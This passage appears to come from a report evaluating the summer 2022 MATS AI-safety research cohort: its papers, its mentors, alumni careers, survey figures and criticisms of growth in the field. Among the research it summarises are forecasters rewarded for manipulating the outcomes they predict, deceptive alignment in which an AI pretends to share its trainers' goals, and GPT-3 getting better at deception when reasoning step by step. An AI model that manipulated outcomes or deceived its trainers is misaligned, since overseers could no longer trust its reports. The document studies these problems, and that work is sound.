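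The error therefore grows with the forecaster's influence, f′. For the squared penalty, g/g′ is p − ½, so the error is at most half the influence. In the example above, the influence is 0.5, so the error can be at most 0.25, and it is 0.2. If the influence were 0.2 and 0.6 were still the accurate forecast, the forecaster would announce about 0.63 and the true probability would be about 0.61.

The error can be made as small as anyone likes by choosing a g that grows exponentially, as e^(Kp), because g/g′ in the formula is then 1/K and K can be large. But such a rule penalizes some mistakes far more than others. Keeping the error below 0.01 with an influence of 0.5 takes K = 50, and the same small misreport then lowers the expected score about 4,000 times as much near a probability of ⅔ as near ½. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with this kind of guarantee has a similar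 defect. A model trained on such a rule might have little incentive to be accurate near ½.

Even this remedy fails when there are three or more outcomes. For a given amount of influence, there is some error that no proper scoring rule can rule out, and this error shrinks only about as fast as the influence does. This is a serious limitation because most useful questions have more than two possible answers.

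The authors ran simulations to see how large the errors might be in practice. They generated 1,000 random worlds with five possible outcomes, 948 of which finished running in time. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast's probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10. Their general limits were usually far above the actual errors in these worlds, though in two-outcome tests they were exact when the influence was 0.5 or less. These are toy worlds with simple linear responses, so the results show that large errors are possible but are weak evidence of how often real forecasts would have them.

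A more promising remedy changes how the forecaster learns. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, which became an appendix to the paper, studies forecasters that treat the world's response as fixed while they improve their forecast. In the example, a forecaster that starts by announcing 1 sees a true probability of 0.8 and announces that next. The true probability then falls to 0.7, then 0.65, and the forecasts settle at 0.6. Training never rewards the forecaster for influencing the world, so it has no incentive to do so. Ordinary language-model training is similar in one respect, since it scores predictions against existing text. Treutlein pointed out in July that this doesn't guarantee how a model will behave when people use it to write something new.

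Accurate forecasts can still be harmful. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Because readers respond to the forecast, announcing 10%, 60% or 90% would each turn out to be accurate. An accurate 10% and an accurate 90% receive the same squared penalty, even though the bank usually fails only after the second. With the learning methods above, the forecast that emerges depends on accidents such as where the forecaster started. The AI therefore isn't choosing the outcome for its own benefit, but it may still settle on a forecast that ruins the bank.

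By July 2022, Chan had already shown in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that proper scoring rules can reward forecasters for manipulating events with two outcomes, and had proposed a simple class of rules to prevent it. Oesterheld and colleagues extended this work to arbitrary responses and more outcomes, and proved what scoring rules can't do. Theirs seems to be the most solid technical result that grew out of the cohort. It is narrower than a plan for safe AI, but its conclusions don't depend on guesses about how future models will work.

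### The other mentors

Leo Gao's stream produced at least one clear output, Andrei Alexandru's *What sorts of systems can be deceptive?*, published on 31 October 2022 under Gao's guidance. Alexandru looked for precursors of deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its trainers' goals, and asked whether developers could change course if they saw them. In his July post on why future advanced AIs might resemble one another, he had named Hubinger as his mentor. Hudson also worked with both mentors, so the scoring-rule paper belongs partly to Gao's stream. The two streams were therefore less separate than they appear from the list of mentors.

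No known output can be confidently credited to the streams of Beth Barnes, Stuart Armstrong, Alex Gray or Mark Xu. LessWrong's list doesn't include mentors, so some of its posts may have come from these streams. For example, the list doesn't show which mentor was behind a well-received August post on overseeing language models through the reasoning they write out. Scholars may also have done work they never published.

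MATS's *Megan Kinniment*, another profile, places Kinniment in the summer cohort and, later, on the Alignment Research Center's evaluations project, which Barnes led. Kinniment may therefore have been in Barnes's stream, but the profile doesn't name a mentor or any work from the summer.

Armstrong's earlier research influenced Hubinger's scholars. He had proposed a "counterfactual oracle", an AI that makes forecasts. People read most of the forecasts without scoring them, but they hide a few at random and score those once the outcomes are known. The AI is rewarded only for forecasts that nobody has read, so it gains nothing by influencing people. Treutlein used this as a model for safe text prediction. Hubinger and colleagues considered a version of it but worried that other AIs might still anticipate the hidden forecast and act on it. This influence doesn't show what Armstrong's own scholars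 did.

The cohort's page on the MATS website also shows two well-known pieces of research that the summer scholars should not get credit for. "SolidGoldMagikarp", by Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, is about strange strings of text that made GPT models misbehave, sometimes by insulting the user. The page dates it to August 2026, but it appeared on LessWrong on 5 February 2023. Rumbelow's earlier posts on the list begin on 11 November 2022, four days after the winter training started, so the research almost certainly came from the winter program.

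The other, "A Toy Model of Universality", examines whether different neural networks learn the same methods for the same mathematical task, and finds mixed evidence. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda wrote it. Nanda wasn't one of the summer's seven mentors but was on the winter list, so this paper most likely came from the winter cohort too.

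## What became of the scholars, and did the program make the difference?

Thomas Larsen and Johannes Treutlein, the two summer 2022 scholars with the clearest records, both stayed in AI safety and credit the program with speeding up their development as researchers. The outcomes of the other 29 are much harder to determine, because the organisers wrote retrospectives on later cohorts but apparently never on this one, and their two alumni surveys combine its scholars with those from other cohorts.

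### Eight weeks in Berkeley

The scholars worked in the Lightcone offices, a Berkeley workspace they shared with other alignment researchers. In advice for later participants, one scholar from Wentworth's stream guessed that at least 15% of the program's value, and probably much more, came from eating lunch and dinner there. The scholar's favourite tactic was to join whatever conversation Wentworth was in. The same people kept turning up at later events in other countries, and the scholar warned that anyone at dinner might be a grantmaker.

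Evening social events ran late and the team met at 10 every morning, so the scholar, who needed ten and a half to twelve hours of sleep, was short of sleep for most of the first three weeks. The scholar thought this destroyed more than 20% of the value of Wentworth's workshops, and that better sleep, food and exercise might have added 5 to 35% to the value of the whole summer. These are one person's guesses, and few people need that much sleep, so they are a poor guide to how much anyone else lost. The claim about meals is easier to believe, because alumni of several cohorts later rated their peers even more highly than their mentors.

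An undated post by a visitor, *a noob goes to the seri mats presentations*, probably describes the end of the summer 2022 program. The visitor struggled to see why the technical projects mattered and was relieved to understand a friend's talk on strategy. The visitor was new to the field, so this confusion is only weak evidence against the research.

Mentors had more serious complaints. A contractor for MATS interviewed seven current and former mentors, mainly about their experiences in the summer and autumn of 2022. The mentors said many scholars lost heart if they didn't quickly find a promising research direction, and didn't know what to do when they got stuck. Many also rarely talked to others in the program, even though the best scholars saved their mentors time by helping each other. The contractor had asked what scholars lacked, so the answers were bound to be critical, but they suggest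 that being around others in the program mainly helped scholars who were already confident enough to approach them.

### Where the scholars went

Thomas Larsen was in Wentworth's stream that summer and worked with Nate Soares of MIRI the following winter (MATS, *Thomas Larsen*). He then worked at MIRI and, according to the Center for AI Policy, did contract work for OpenAI. He founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, and later became a researcher at the AI Futures Project. There he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop. He has also been a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which had helped pay for his cohort. MATS now lists him as a mentor.

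Larsen says he learned alignment more than three times as fast as he would have otherwise. Taken literally, that means he learned as much in eight weeks in Berkeley as he would have in nearly six months alone. Unusually, he also says what he would have done instead, which was to teach himself infra-Bayesianism, the mathematical theory behind Vanessa Kosoy's alignment work, because he liked maths. He was therefore already on his way into the field, and the program changed his speed and direction. His policy work and forecasts are harder to credit to a summer of alignment theory, since they came years later, and especially since he did a second cohort in between.

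Treutlein began a PhD at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI after the summer and has worked at Anthropic since 2024, testing its alignment methods for weaknesses, according to MATS. In a testimonial on MATS's alumni page, he says the program worked as a "matchmaker" between him and Hubinger, and that joining Hubinger's projects would otherwise have been harder. This modest claim is believable. Hubinger also moved to Anthropic, so the introduction may have helped Treutlein later too.

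MATS may not have led to Treutlein's doctorate. An undated profile from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, describes him as an incoming Berkeley student who was already studying whether trained models learn goals that hold up in new situations. If he started in autumn 2022, Berkeley must have accepted him before MATS began. In that case, the program gave him a collaborator and two good papers but did not bring him into alignment research.

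Several others stayed close to MATS, including Quintin Pope, who returned as a winter mentor. David Udell co-wrote a paper on steering language models that MATS lists under *Winter 2023*, so the next cohort also contributed to his later work. Vivek Hebbar, another winter mentor, seems to be the alumnus who later led a team at MIRI. If so, he must have been in either the first trial or the summer cohort, because no other cohort had finished when the organisers listed him in September 2022.

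Megan Kinniment may well have been in the summer 2022 cohort, but her MATS profile doesn't confirm it. The profile doesn't name her cohort and only includes a stock paragraph about summer 2022. The same paragraph appears in MATS's *Dane Sherburn*, which places Sherburn in an autumn 2022 cohort under William Saunders of OpenAI. Kinniment is now at METR, which grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluations project, and leads its work on creating benchmarks, according to METR. She has also become a MATS mentor.

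The stock paragraph also appears on the profile of Jay Bailey, who almost certainly belonged to the winter cohort. In *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*, Bailey describes taking Alignment 201 and mentions an upcoming two months in Berkeley under Owain Evans, who was a mentor that winter but not in the summer. Bailey also wonders how FTX might affect future funding, which fits a post written in the weeks after the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022.

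Jay Bailey's experience is still useful for judging the testimonials. The MATS testimonial *Jay Bailey* quotes him calling the program "an excellent environment to get productive work done", but in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* he writes that he didn't get a lot done there. Evans's projects weren't ready when the scholars arrived. While they waited, Bailey and another scholar found in a day or two that GPT-3 became better at deception when it reasoned step by step, but Evans asked them not to publish in case it helped others make models more capable. Bailey also blamed himself for aiming to get into MATS rather than to do particular research, and for spending time on mathematics when his strength was engineering.

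Both of Bailey's statements can be sincere. He met his next collaborator at the Lightcone offices and later got a job with the British government's AI task force. He has since left Britain's AI Security Institute, and MATS now lists him at Arcadia Impact. But a reader who saw only the testimonial would not learn how badly the research went, and most of the praise on MATS's website has no second account to check it against.

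### The alumni surveys

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, from the original trial to summer 2023. It got 72 replies, a 46% response rate, which implies about 157 alumni. If summer 2022 scholars replied at the same rate as everyone else, about 14 of the replies are theirs. MATS gives no breakdown by program, so the real number could be well above or below that.

Of those who replied, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, 78% in total. One respondent in the published statistics (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities, that is, on making AI more powerful. MATS had first reported 7%, but corrected the figure after finding that some answers fell outside the survey's scope or came in too late. In all, it disclosed three alumni working on capabilities.

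The 78% covers only alumni who chose to answer the survey, and those who had left the field had less reason to. About 56 respondents were in alignment work, or 36% of all 157 alumni. The true share is therefore between 36%, if none of the 85 who didn't reply were doing such work, and 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone isn't enough to narrow the range, or to calculate one for the summer 2022 cohort.

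Since starting MATS, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, most commonly posts on LessWrong. MATS also reports that "for 78% of respondents" the publication possibly or probably would not have happened without the program. This presumably means 78% of those who had published, since only 68% of respondents had published anything. That is about 38 people, a little over half of all respondents. The figure also includes people who answered only "possibly", which almost anyone who wrote something with a mentor could say.

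The more specific answers were less impressive. Ten percent of respondents said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, another 14% said by one to six months, and 8% said it had made their work much better. While 63% had met a research collaborator, 15% had made none of the kinds of connection the survey asked about. Respondents rated their peers slightly above their mentors, with 82% calling peers the most valuable or a significant part of the program's value, against 72% for mentorship. Mentors with little time or experience helped scholars least. Lack of time could have been a problem in summer 2022, when each mentor had more than four scholars on average.

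Some alumni thought MATS had set them back:

- One called the experience slightly negative overall. It had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community and slowed their involvement, though they didn't blame only MATS.
- An engineer thought they might have improved more by staying in their old job, which had harder technical problems.
- One wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS and was less than 70% sure that the change was good.
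- Others mentioned a strained relationship with a PhD supervisor, less time to learn programming, and research time lost to preparing proposals and talks.

MATS doesn't say which cohorts these respondents attended. Their answers also don't show how common bad experiences were, since people put off the field altogether were probably among the least likely to reply.

A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, adds almost nothing about the early cohorts. MATS received 123 replies from alumni of every period, but its table of outcomes covers only the 106 people from the fourth cohort onward. At most 17 replies came from people whose last cohort was earlier, and summer 2022 was only one of those cohorts. When respondents explained how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS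 concludes that skills came up less often than connections and credentials, but this is true only if the last three answers are added together, since skills were the most common single answer.

MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the results as roughly an upper bound on its impact. They may not be one, though, because the analysis counts missing answers as "no", which lowers the figures.

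Even a perfect response rate wouldn't show what the program caused, because mentors selected strictly and many applicants were trying to enter the field anyway. A better test would compare scholars with applicants whom mentors only just rejected. If 70% of scholars and 60% of those applicants were doing alignment research two years later, that would suggest the program had an effect of about ten percentage points. No such comparison seems to exist for summer 2022. The closest substitute is an optional question that 17 of 60 scholars answered in summer 2023 about how usefully they would have spent their time without MATS. Nine said somewhat less usefully, and eight said much less usefully. Those answers are encouraging, but most scholars didn't respond, and those who did had all chosen MATS over the alternative.

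MATS probably sped up some careers and put people in touch who would have taken longer to meet. Larsen, Treutlein and many survey respondents describe this. There is much weaker evidence that it brought in people who would otherwise have stayed out of alignment research. The strongest claim on the alumni page is that the research organisation Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", but it comes from Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, who was a scholar in the winter cohort, not the summer one.

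### What changed in the winter

The next cohort kept the same basic design and stipends but had far more people helping the scholars, as MATS announced in September 2022.

| | Summer 2022 | Winter 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentors | 7 | 17 on the announced list |
| Online phase | Four weeks of reading at about 10 hours a week, then a two-week sprint | Six weeks at 10 to 20 hours a week |
| Berkeley | Eight weeks | Eight weeks |
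| Help beyond the mentor | Seminars, workshops and peers | Also teaching assistants, scholar support staff and a community manager |
| Afterwards | Possible further funding at the mentor's discretion | Possible two-month extension in Berkeley or London |

Scholar support was the most direct answer to the mentors' complaints. Staff met scholars one-to-one to help them plan their research and get unstuck, which also saved mentors time. Kidd's *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023) explains that the program kept this support separate from evaluation because scholars might hide problems from a mentor who would help decide whether they could continue. But Bailey's slow winter shows the limits of this support, since staff could hardly make up for projects that weren't ready.

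The London program is harder to tie to one cohort. In October 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $457,380 to Conjecture, an alignment company, for office space and operations there. In *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London*, Open Philanthropy says the money was for an extension of a cohort "that started in Berkeley". That could have meant the summer scholars, who had just finished, or the winter scholars, who weren't due in Berkeley until January but might move to London after February. The winter announcement makes the winter cohort somewhat more likely.

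### Was the field growing too fast?

Since summer 2022, Kidd writes, MATS has been trying to "parallelize" AI safety, which means getting more people working on different approaches at once. Critics of this kind of growth worried mainly that there wouldn't be enough jobs, that some trainees would end up making AI more capable, and that so many newcomers would lower the standard of thinking in the field.

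The worry about jobs applies strongly to the summer cohort. The organisers expected scholars to join an alignment organisation, return to academia, or fund their own research with grants, and they named the FTX Future Fund as one of two likely funders. FTX collapsed about two months after the scholars were due to leave Berkeley. Kidd answered in 2023 that alumni were starting teams that hired others, including Apollo and Hebbar's team at MIRI, that more funders would arrive, and that people who went back to academia or industry could still be useful later. These teams provided jobs, but there were too few of them to guarantee work for everyone. One respondent to the 2024 survey had been applying for safety jobs for years, found living on short grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt that their work would make a difference.

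On capabilities, Kidd argued that most scholars would have worked in AI anyway, and that the program deliberately paid less than an industry internship. He also estimated that one more typical MATS scholar working on safety is worth five to ten typical capabilities researchers. On that estimate, one extra safety researcher would make up for five extra people the program sent into capabilities work.

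That calculation is too generous to MATS. It compares scholars with typical capabilities researchers, many of whom Kidd thinks do "pointless stuff", but mentors chose scholars for their technical ability, so those who went into capabilities work might be much better than typical. It also assumes that the safety researcher wouldn't have worked on safety without MATS, which the alumni surveys can't establish. Still, the harm was probably small. Even if all three alumni whom MATS disclosed as working on capabilities had come from the summer cohort, they would have been a tenth of it.

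One commenter thought the concern was out of date by 2023, because everybody already knew that AI was where to go for money or status. This defence is weaker for the summer cohort, because the organisers chose those scholars in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT made AI famous. At that time, a training program could more easily have drawn in someone who would otherwise have done something else.

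Another commenter pointed out that the criticism about standards combined two problems. Newcomers may defer too much to their mentors, or they may learn too little from them and pick up naive ideas from each other. Kidd mostly addressed deference. He said scholars owned their projects, could change mentors, and had far more contact with their peers than with their mentors, which encouraged them to question assumptions. But someone worried about naive ideas would see that time among beginners as part of the problem.

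Scholars showed little sign of deferring too much in summer 2022, judging by Larsen's survey of the field and Team Shard's apparent disagreement with Wentworth. Lack of guidance was a more realistic concern, given the number of scholars per mentor and how often mentors said scholars got stuck. Kidd mentions scholar support in his reply, but that began only in the winter, so it can't answer the criticism for the summer.

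MATS has since become much larger, and Kidd now says it has supported 446 researchers. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he recalls an influential 2022 memo that warned against diluting the field, and points out that the leading AI companies then doubled or tripled in size each year without seeming to worry about dilution. This is a fair argument that caution has drawbacks if the people building AI aren't cautious too, but a poor argument that fast growth does no harm to research. A company can judge its new staff fairly soon by whether its products work, but alignment researchers often can't agree on whether a result is progress.
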